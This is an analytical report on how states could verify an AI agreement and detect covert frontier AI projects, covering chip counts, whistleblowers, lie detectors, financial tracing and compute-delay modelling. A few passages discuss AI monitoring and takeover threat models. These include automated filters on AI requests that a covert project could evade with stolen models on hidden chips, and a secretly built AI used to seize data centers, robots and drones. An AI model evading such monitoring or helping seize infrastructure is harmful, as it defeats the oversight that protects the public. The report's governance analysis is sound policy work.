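In 2025 the Oxford-led *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated which kinds of agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on computing in data centers | No | Yes |
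| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Finding covert work at declared sites depends mostly on being able to verify rules on computing in data centers. To do this, the Oxford group proposes installing simple monitoring hardware in data centers and building a separate data center, verified by both sides, for confidential checks. Its pessimistic assumptions include that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that an agreement might have to cover them. Much like Daley, the group considers the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

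Five years is a long time if the leading companies are speeding up as METR believes, and governments can't count on those five years having begun in 2025. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo develops verification technology and has a commercial interest in whether it is needed, but a public request from the companies that inspectors would monitor is still significant.

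Chinese and Western researchers have begun to describe the options together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to oversight, FlashProve to proofs, and monitoring devices in data centers to infrastructure. The researchers stress that the methods vary in maturity, and that the two countries would need ways to develop them that both could trust. They are not negotiators, so their agreement shows that such a discussion is possible, but not that either government would accept the results.

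The official talks are likely to begin with less. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that any discussion of AI safety between the two governments is vulnerable to disputes over intent, access, verification and security. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favors a more modest course, "AI safety in parallel". Parallel efforts might make both countries' companies safer, but without shared checks neither government would have much new evidence about what the other was hiding.

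Fingerprints and random samples at commercial data centers are probably the easiest intrusive checks to accept, because a rival would learn little more than whether each sample passed. Checks at military and intelligence sites are much harder to accept. Governments might agree to exempt a few of these sites, but a larger exemption would reduce what inspections could prove. Even 1 percent of the world's AI compute at exempt sites would be enough to complete a frontier training run within a few months.

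## Tracing people and money

The checks described so far start from chips or buildings. Someone looking for a better way to train AI may need few chips and no special building, but still has to find colleagues, pay them and trust them not to talk. Tracing people and money may therefore reveal some projects that satellites and chip counts miss.

### How little hardware research needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 technical improvements behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and works out from the original papers how much hardware the inventors used. About half needed no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat all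 the training in their paper in a little over a day.

The usual reply is that researchers eventually have to show that their ideas work at scale. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests on larger models, so they understate how much computing power the inventors and their successors used. The amount of hardware used to develop new improvements has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. But Barnett expects that researchers short of chips would learn to use them more efficiently.

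The reply is only partly convincing, because 1,000 H100s are just a tenth of the number at which satellites become useful. A chip dealer, a bank or an unhappy employee is more likely to notice a project that grows to this size.

Inspectors could at least stop a covert team from borrowing a large declared data center for its final training run. Scher suggests they review the training code there, probably with automated tools, and look for unfamiliar methods. This would not affect training on hidden chips.

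### Eight ways to look for a covert project

Scher's June 2026 paper catalogs 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with restrictions on AI research. Twelve apply to declared organizations, five to declared chips, and three would limit the spread of dangerous models and methods. The other eight are for finding or preventing covert projects. The table lists them in Scher's informal order of priority.

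| Measure | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | US rewards for reporting securities fraud | A small, loyal team may never talk |
| Intelligence on known high-risk people and organizations | Ordinary intelligence work | Other countries can't easily check the results |
| Intelligence to find unknown ones | Searches for secret weapons programs | Research leaves few physical traces |
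| Interviews with researchers and officials | Chemical Weapons Convention | People can lie |
| International search warrants | Challenge inspections | No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection |
| Public orders from leaders to obey the ban | A 1973 order to CIA staff to report improper activities | A dishonest leader can give the same order |
| Lie detectors | Tests for CIA and NSA staff | They are too inaccurate for screening |
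| Sting operations | Drug, terrorism and weapons cases | They catch only people who trust the wrong recruiter |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against covert projects. An agency that already suspects a laboratory can intercept its messages, look for payments for chips or new staff, and talk to people who know the researchers. Finding an unknown project is harder, because the agency must first work out who might have the skill and motive. Academics who defy a ban as a matter of principle may give themselves away by publishing their results or organizing meetings, but a government project is unlikely to do either.

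Making the research illegal would also discourage people from doing it. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Fear of prison would probably deter companies and independent researchers, but not people whose government had ordered them to do the work.

A search warrant could be useful even against a small team, because researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) would instead allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But its Executive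 Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which no single member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can do.

### Rewards and asylum for insiders

Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has rewarded people who report financial misconduct. If original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. Scher says the SEC has paid more than $2 billion so far and considers the scheme a direct model for AI.

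The scheme also shows how much sorting a tip line requires. In fiscal year 2025, the commission paid more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The commission received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people.

Payments are also unpredictable. The commission denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Later that year the same outlet reported that awards to 25 people had reached $88 million. An insider who risks prison or worse by exposing a government's secret would want a more reliable promise of payment.

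Fines pay for the SEC's whistleblower awards, but nobody can fine a secret government laboratory, so the members of an agreement would have to fund an AI scheme. The SEC reduced four awards in 2025 because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An AI scheme would need to forgive participants, because most people with firsthand knowledge of a covert project would have worked on it.

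Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and contracts that forbid whistleblowing would be void. A 1949 US law similarly let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year, along with their immediate families. The draft does not promise cash, because some governments might see it as paying citizens to betray their country.

Generous offers can also attract liars. An Iraqi code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told intelligence officers that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used this story to argue for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had made it up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends paying only when investigators can confirm a report independently. That would discourage people from making up reports for money, but a government that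 wants a reason to attack may not wait for confirmation.

Employees also need a safe way to report. Encrypted messages offer little protection if the employer has a camera above the employee's desk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building controlled by the inspectors, where everyone stays for the same length of time so that the employer can't tell who talked to the inspectors. A hidden project would not send its staff, but employees of the companies that supplied its chips, power equipment or buildings might attend and report what they knew.

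The more people know about a secret AI project, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. "GPT-4 Technical Report" lists 287 contributors, and "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" lists 529. If each of 300 insiders independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation each year, the chance of at least one report in a year would be about 95 percent (1 − 0.99^300). With ten insiders, it would be less than 10 percent.

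The true rate could be much lower than 1 percent. The Soviet biological program lasted about 17 years before a defector exposed it. If, for illustration, 1,000 people understood its real purpose, that is one decisive defection per 17,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 300 insiders would have less than a 2 percent chance of exposure in a year. Insiders' silence is therefore good evidence that no secret project exists where people can speak freely and leave the country, but not where a state controls their families, careers and travel.

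### Interviews and lie detectors

Inspectors could also question researchers who have not volunteered information. Scher and Thiergart rate both interviews and whistleblower programs as highly feasible, and think governments could have them ready in less than a year.

They would hold the interviews in neutral places and guarantee the researchers' safety. Scher, by contrast, suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct by the foreign inspectors. But that oversight could frighten the researcher. In Iraq before the 2003 war, many scientists at first refused to speak to inspectors without an official or a tape recorder in the room.

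As a rough calculation, suppose that 50 out of 5,000 researchers secretly work on a covert project, and that one in ten interviews with them reveals something useful. If inspectors interview 300 researchers at random, they have a 26 percent chance of learning about the project. If they interview everyone, the chance is more than 99 percent. This assumes that the 50 make mistakes independently, but a competent project would train them all to tell the same story.

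A reliable lie detector would solve this problem, so Scher proposes funding research into one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend this because governments could abuse the technology. They could use it on dissidents as well as AI researchers.

The polygraph, the existing technology, records breathing, blood flow and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know whether the test could identify spies in its laboratories. It found that polygraphs distinguished lies from the truth much better than chance, though far from perfectly, in investigations of specific incidents, but were not accurate enough for screening employees. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002)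 quotes the committee's chair as saying that the test was too blunt an instrument to rely on for national security.

Screening fails mainly because so few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose that ten of 5,000 researchers belong to a covert project, and that a test flags 80 percent of the guilty and 15 percent of the innocent. It would flag eight members of the project and about 750 other people. An examiner could flag fewer innocent people by setting a stricter standard, but the National Research Council found that tests that flag very few people miss most of those who are lying. Spies are rarer still, and the council expected a sensitive test to implicate at least hundreds of innocent employees for each spy it caught.

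People can also learn to manipulate their responses, and a government could train its researchers to do so. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. The council found no alternative that performed better, although it thought methods based on brain activity had some promise.

Scher points out that even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. This is reasonable when inspectors already have a tip about a particular site and can ask 20 people specific questions about it. But passing the test should count little in anyone's favor, and the council worried that officials who trusted the test too much would relax other precautions. Some guilty people confess because they believe the machine works, but the council found no evidence that they confess more readily when the polygraph is real than when it is fake.

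### How many people could do the work

The fewer people who can advance frontier AI, the easier it is to keep track of them. Scher and colleagues estimate the sizes of several groups.

| Group | Estimated number | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | The head of an Amazon laboratory would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget |
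| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Six developers credited 2,708 people, and other companies have more |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | Company headcounts, including many staff with no technical role |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of online courses and AI platforms |

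A project could need far fewer people than the tens of thousands in Scher's overall estimate. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, and the one on Kimi K2, another Chinese model, lists 168. A secret project that recruited 200 people from the top companies would take 4 percent of their technical staff, and colleagues would probably notice. But 200 promising people chosen from the 70,000 who attend conferences would be only 0.3 percent of that group.

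The draft agreement would let inspectors monitor where people with experience in restricted research now work. They might look into a well-known researcher who resigns without naming a new employer, several members of one team who move to the same remote town, or a small firm that advertises for engineers to run a large cluster it is not known to own. Most of these cases would have innocent explanations. If inspectors lost track of 5 percent of researchers each year, they would have 250 cases to check among 5,000 people, or 3,500 among 70,000.

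Governments could offer other work to people who might otherwise be tempted to join a covert project. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center, which helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. A ban on frontier AI research would leave many highly paid people looking for jobs, so a similar program might be worthwhile even if it never revealed a violation.

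### What the Manhattan Project gave away

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a good test of these signals. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and many of the country's leading physicists moved to a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. American physicists had already begun to withhold papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes the bomb possible.

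In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on fission. He found that American and British scientists had almost stopped publishing on the subject. Because fission was one of the most exciting fields in physics, he concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one too.

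Flyorov was right, but Moscow had an earlier warning. In the autumn of 1941, a Soviet spy in London had reported on British plans for a bomb. At least four people at Los Alamos later passed secrets to the Soviet Union, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Stalin's government approved a small nuclear project in September 1942, but it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter contributed.

Germany and Japan learned far less, even though a Cleveland newspaper described a mysterious New Mexico town run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in March 1944. Captured German physicists were astonished when they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945. The project was an open secret to a government with sympathizers inside it, but its size alone did not expose it to governments without them.

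The Soviet Union kept its discovery of the Manhattan Project quiet and used stolen designs to build its own bomb. A country that found a rival's covert AI project might do the same, so an inspectorate can't assume that intelligence agencies will tell it what they know.

Flyorov's method would be less reliable for AI. Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so silence is not unusual. Under the draft agreement, publishing prohibited research would be a violation, so honest researchers would stop publishing it at the same time as dishonest ones. Inspectors would have to look for people who also stopped publishing on permitted topics.

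### Following the money

Large projects are expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost about $310 million. They would draw around 14 megawatts of electricity, which would cost about $10 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner might split these payments among several companies, but someone would still have to sell the chips, supply the power and lease the building.

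Anti-money-laundering rules address a similar problem. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and investigators then look for connections between transactions that seem harmless on their own. An informal proposal would apply this approach to AI by combining company registers, public contracts, building permits, electricity data and job advertisements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that customs records could help governments track the main components of a data center.

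Suppose three new companies each buy 3,000 AI chips and say they plan to rent them out. No purchase stands out on its own. But if the companies share a director, have no customers, and pay a fourth firm that has leased an old factory with a 13-megawatt power connection, investigators have good reason to visit the factory. Cloud providers could look for similar links among customers who rent chips through separate accounts.

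Auditors could also check whether an organization's spending makes sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The company could forge its accounts, but its finance staff would then know about the fraud and might report it.

The record of anti-money-laundering work is discouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. In Europe, banks sent in plenty of warnings, but investigators could not follow up on most of them. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports further.

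These figures probably understate how well financial monitoring could detect AI projects. Seizing money is harder than noticing a payment. Drug dealers can also spend their profits on almost anything, while an AI project has to buy specialized chips from a few suppliers. An inspectorate would also look for a small number of large buyers rather than millions of petty criminals. But nobody has tested such a system on AI, and it would be unwise to assume it would find most private projects.

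It would find fewer government projects. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, and $310 million is about 0.3 percent of that. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which was less than 1 percent of American war spending. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman still began asking in 1943 about one of its sites, an enormous unexplained plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did. An investigator who traces money to a government's secret budget may have found something important, but usually can't go further without that government's help.

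Financial monitoring is also nearly useless for detecting the smallest projects. At $2 an hour per chip, renting eight H100s for a year costs about $140,000, which many software companies could spend without attracting attention.

### When AI systems replace the researchers

All methods that rely on people become weaker as AI systems take over more of the research. A project that once needed 300 researchers might need ten managers and technicians, with copies of an AI model doing the rest. Former colleagues would notice fewer disappearances, inspectors would have fewer people to interview, and the owner could limit hiring to the most loyal staff. By the earlier calculation, the chance that an insider would report the project in a given year would fall from 95 percent to less than 10 percent.

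*Verifying International Agreements on AI* replies that some people would remain, including senior officials and the workers who build and maintain data centers. It also suggests training AI systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. The owner could remove this training, but whoever removed it would then know about the violation. That helps a little, although one trusted engineer is a much smaller risk to the owner than hundreds of employees.

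Inspectors could also monitor AI systems more closely than they monitor people. Scher notes that this raises fewer legal and moral objections, and suggests that automated filters could check requests to AI models on declared chips for signs of forbidden research. A covert project could avoid the filters by running a capable model on its own hidden chips. It might steal that model, and Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state.

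As long as research depends on human experts, a covert project has to hide both its people and its chips. Scher writes that once AI systems can do the research alone, a covert project needs only the chips. Inspectors could then know where every leading researcher was and still have little idea whether a secret project existed.

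## Estimates of how large and how fast a covert project could be

If AI systems can do the research, a covert project needs little besides chips. The danger then depends on how many chips the project can hide and how quickly they could produce a more capable AI. Nobody has measured either, but a few people have made estimates. The most detailed are in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A.

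In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. They move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit, require companies to publish their AI research, and gradually raise a shared limit on AI ability. Each country can destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

### How many chips China could hide

The group estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could secretly hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute when the deal begins. This assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year earlier, that the United States carries out the group's policies just as competently, and that American officials get no unambiguous evidence of cheating. They might still strongly suspect it, for example because sales records are inconsistent, without being able to prove it.

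Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, says that most of the other chips are in data centers too large to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The Megaspeed case suggests that such records can have large gaps, though a treaty would give investigators more power to fill them.

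In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as in May 2026. That would take growth of about 2.4 times a year, slower than in 2025. An interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of that total is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The group's median is 1.5 million, or 0.75 percent, but the figure is only about 500,000, or 0.25 percent, in the branch of the scenario where China cheats. One member of the group has said that the median does not yet account for the chance of detection, which may be why the branch uses a smaller number.

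Astral Codex Ten gives another figure, that investigators could locate "at least 98.5%" of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent would be 3 million H100-equivalents, twice the median. Because the post says "at least", 98.5 percent is probably the pessimistic end of the interval, rounded up.

These are small shares of the world's compute but larger shares of China's. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that were still true in 2029, China could hide 0.1 percent of the world's compute by diverting about one in 90 of its chips. To hide 1.4 percent, it would have to divert about one in six, which many more people would notice.

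### A guess with little data behind it

The MIRI Technical Governance Team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. That is 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the May 2026 stock of 20 million, a range that contains the AI Futures Project's whole interval. In absolute terms the guess seems much more optimistic, with an upper end only a third of the AI Futures Project's median, because that median is for the much larger stock of 2029.

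This agreement is not very reassuring. The MIRI researcher who made the guess prefaced it with "Nobody knows" and gave no calculation. The closest thing to a measurement is Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling, and its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents is above the top of the MIRI range. Many smuggled chips probably run in ordinary Chinese data centers whose owners could declare them, so smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden. Still, the lower half of the MIRI range looks hard to achieve without years of preparation.

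### Why a small share should mean slow progress

One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* was baffled that, in the branch where China cheats, the covert project seemed to need more than ten years to do one year's work. In an open race, the scenario's leading developers would reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the deal takes full effect, but the covert project seemed to need until about 2044.

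One of the authors replied that compute drives progress, and that the covert project would have 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world would have 200 million. About half of the world's total would go to AI research and development, so the covert project would have 0.5 percent as much compute for this work as all the other developers together.

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess, based on a model, that a developer with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long to make the same progress, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

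The model divides a developer's compute among experiments, AI researchers and the training of new models. With a tenth of the chips, the developer can do only a tenth as much training. Its research on better methods slows by less than that, because discoveries grow more slowly than the number of experiments. But the smaller developer needs better methods to reach the same level of ability, so by the time it gets there, it has used up more of the easy ideas than a larger rival would have.

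If *k* is the factor by which compute falls, *r* is the factor by which research on methods slows as a direct result, and *b* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, the total delay is

N = r^(1/(1+b)) × k^(b/(1+b))

The delay would be *r* if ideas never got harder to find (*b* = 0), and would approach *k* if they got harder extremely fast. With a tenth of the compute (*k* = 10) and illustrative values of *r* = 4 and *b* = 1, the delay is the square root of 40, or a little over six.

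Under the model's assumptions, a second tenfold cut in compute multiplies the time by six again, so a developer with a hundredth of the compute takes about 36 times as long. The table applies this rule to the group's estimates, with the illustrative assumption that the leading company would have used a fifth of the scenario's 100 million H100-equivalents, or 20 million, for research and development.

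| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's 200 million | Time to make one year of the leader's progress | Range, from the 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 36 years | 12 to 64 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 18 years | 7 to 28 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7.5 years | 4 to 10 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 4.6 years | 3 to 6 years |

The author's reply therefore holds for a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. It is weaker for the group's own median of 1.5 million, because a project of that size would reach superintelligence in the late 2030s, before the scenario's deal has served its purpose. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. That is longer than the time in the table, perhaps because the group counts delays this simple calculation omits.

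All these times rely on extrapolating the model a long way. The modelers warn that its assumption about how research responds to compute might not hold even for a tenfold cut in compute today. Larsen adds that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now.

A slow project might also wear out its chips. One critic of the scenario believes that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, and asked whether the group had allowed for this. Suppose that hidden chips fail at a steady rate, last five years on average and can't be replaced. Under the same model, a stock that starts at 1.5 million chips would make only as much progress in its whole lifetime as a constant stock of that size would make in 6.4 years. The project needs 7.5 years of progress at that constant size, so it would never finish. Chip lifetimes could matter as much as the number of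 chips hidden, but there is hardly any public evidence about them.

### A small share of a very large total

A share of 0.25 percent matters most in a race, where a project that moves at an eighteenth of everyone else's pace will lose. Under an agreement, the others have slowed down or stopped, and the covert project only has to reach a dangerous level of ability eventually, so the number of chips it has matters more than its share.

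The hidden stocks of compute in the scenario are large in absolute terms. If the world had 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 to 2.3 million of them. The group's median covert project would therefore have about as much compute as a leading AI developer had a few years earlier, and better methods for using it.

The difference between share and size became important when one critic proposed a simpler agreement, in which governments would destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines that make new ones. The critic expected that even if the agreement failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

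One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more dangerous. A secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents gives its owner little advantage in a world with 200 million, where it is 0.05 percent of the total. It might give a large advantage if most of the others were destroyed, since it would be 10 percent of a remaining total of one million. By 2040 the covert project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and be close to automating AI research, while diplomats were still negotiating how to restart the permitted work.

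The critic thought Plan A was the more vulnerable of the two. If someone secretly built a smarter AI under Plan A, they could use it to take control of some of the enormous public data centers, robots and drones. Without these, the AI's owner would have to build them first, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. This argument assumes that superhuman AI needs a lot of physical equipment to be dangerous, so it is weak if a few hidden data centers are enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a biological weapon.

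### Methods that a covert project could copy

A covert team would find it difficult to hide chips, but it could easily copy the methods that Plan A would require developers to publish. The AI Futures Project wants permitted AI to improve mainly through more chips, with little new research on methods, so that there is less to copy. It also expects companies to invest less in discoveries that they can't keep to themselves. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, has conceded that most of the slowdown in this research would still have to come from regulation.

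In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, Tom Davidson points out that under Plan A, companies would publish new methods before an international consortium decided which ones were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could gain a big advantage almost immediately by using all the banned methods.

That advantage could cancel the shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies often find improvements worth about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. Suppose the banned list included one tenfold improvement and two twofold ones, and their effects multiplied. For training, 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would then be worth 20 million running permitted methods, which is as many as the leading company has in the table. Real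 improvements may overlap, and some may work well only in very large training runs, but the covert project could still do quite large runs.

Another critic would restrict publication by law, as the United States does with nuclear weapons research, and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. A reader objected that both governments would then learn about any extremely efficient method, and either could secretly use it. Sharing only between the two governments helps fewer possible cheats than publishing everything, but those two are the best able to run a covert project. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, also worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support.

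New hardware could also undermine the estimates. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog predicted that analog chips, which calculate directly with physical processes, would start to spread between 2030 and 2035 and could be at least a million times as efficient as today's chips. The prediction is speculative, but the deal would have to last through those years. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements of this kind will become impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few computers.

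### Models that a covert project could copy

The group's model also assumes that a developer who loses most of its chips keeps its best AI. A covert project may start without the best AI, and it would progress more slowly if it had to train a model from scratch. But it can download a good model, since in late 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were only months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap is larger if the leading companies' unreleased models are included.

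If these gaps last until an agreement begins, a covert project could start less than a year behind the public frontier without stealing anything. An agreement could ban new open-weight releases, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

A covert project could close the rest of the gap by theft. In the scenario, members of the agreement soon become confident that they can prevent theft, and they resume building more capable AI in January 2030. Larsen asks whether anyone could know this so early. Members could stay paused for longer if they were not confident, but the plan depends on their eventually agreeing that they can prevent theft. Larsen also wants better ways to limit distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. A covert project could do this through ordinary-looking accounts, without access to the original model's weights.

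Each time the permitted ceiling rises, there is a better model to steal. If a covert project could copy each new permitted model, it would keep up with the frontier however few chips it had, and would need its own chips only for the final step. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would take about four years to complete a final step worth six months of the leader's progress.

### Automated researchers and a late start

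One reader worried that a covert project could run a huge number of artificial researchers. A stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents performs at least 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second. If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, as the reader assumed, the chips could run the equivalent of 1.5 million brains, 300 times the estimated technical staff of the top AI companies.

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, so the total is very uncertain, but the basic worry is reasonable. The AI Futures Project's model already includes automated researchers and assumes they would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Chips running the researchers can't also run the experiments, so a project with few chips would still be slow. This argument holds only if the automated researchers don't find ways to learn much more from each experiment.

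Automation would also let a covert project overcome a lack of top researchers, if its AI systems were as good as those researchers. The MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that frontier methods would improve at about a third of their current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them.

The date of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. One author considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal starts at that point or later than if it starts well before. According to the table, a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need 15 years to reach superintelligence if it were two years away at the leader's pace, but less than two years if it were three months away. A late start would also leave inspectors with more chips to find, because the world's stock is growing fast.

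### Would a government try?

The critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry doubted that either superpower would start a covert project, because governments willing to accept such a drastic agreement would be afraid of AI and would expect to be caught. The critic put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at more than 70 percent.

Another participant replied that fear would not remove the temptation, because each government could still gain power over the other by building an AI slightly more capable than the agreement allowed. If both were more afraid, they would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed that too. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep agreements even when they would gain by cheating.

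Most states have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Some of its scientists believed the Americans were cheating too, so a government may start a covert project out of fear as well as ambition.

### How sure anyone could be by 2040

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. One reason is better technology, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to check what an AI system is doing without revealing private data. Without these, the group is less sure, but it still thinks inspectors would very probably detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents.

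Neither technology is ready. Existing lie detectors are not accurate enough for screening. Kokotajlo estimated about a two-in-three chance of developing the kind described in the scenario if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts. He put the chance at about 95 percent with superintelligence, but an agreement would need the lie detectors before superintelligence exists. When a reader asked what would happen if they weren't developed, Kokotajlo replied that the case for Plan A did not depend on them.

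Confidence that no covert project exists depends to a large extent on reliable lie detectors, even if the plan as a whole may not. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a covert project exists. If lie detectors and other methods would expose it 99 percent of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to 0.25 percent. If they would expose it only 70 percent of the time, the critic's figure, a clean result reduces the chance to 7 percent. Few governments would be very confident with a 7 percent chance remaining.

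Even a perfect lie detector would help only if inspectors could question the leaders, generals and engineers most likely to know about a secret project, and a government could refuse to allow that. The tools for checking AI systems privately work only at declared sites.

A reader also quoted the plan's figure of 99.99 percent confidence that inspectors had verified 99.9 percent of the world's compute. That would be very hard to achieve, since current estimates of the world's total can differ by several million H100-equivalents. It would still leave 0.1 percent unverified, or 200,000 H100-equivalents in a world of 200 million. If inspectors reach that confidence only in 2040, it would not protect the world during the ten years before.

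### A supervised project to estimate the danger

If all open work on frontier AI stops, governments will gradually lose track of what a covert project could do. Some critics of the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed halt say it would leave governments "flying blind". One response is a "shadow" project, in which international authorities would give a closely supervised team as many chips as they thought a covert project might have, and see how far the team got. If the team came close to something dangerous, the authorities would know to search harder or lower the limit on unmonitored chips.

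An obvious objection to a shadow project is that, if it succeeded, it would create the danger it was meant to measure. To the MIRI researcher who discussed the idea, it sometimes sounded like a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", and at other times like the ordinary practice of hiring people to attack a computer system to find its weaknesses. That comparison works only if the team can stop before creating that danger. The researcher pointed out that if international supervision made this kind of work safe, there would be little need for a halt.

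The authorities would also have to choose the shadow project's size. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of the MIRI guess, it might find nothing alarming while a covert project with 500,000 was close to success. With 500,000, it might build something dangerous that no real covert project could have built. Its staff would also know the most efficient methods in the world, which people running a covert project would most want to steal.

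A safer version might only reproduce the abilities of older AI systems, using fewer and fewer chips. Governments would learn how quickly methods were improving without creating anything more capable than existing AI. But they would have to guess whether the same improvements would work in more capable systems, and a covert team might find a better method that the official team had missed.
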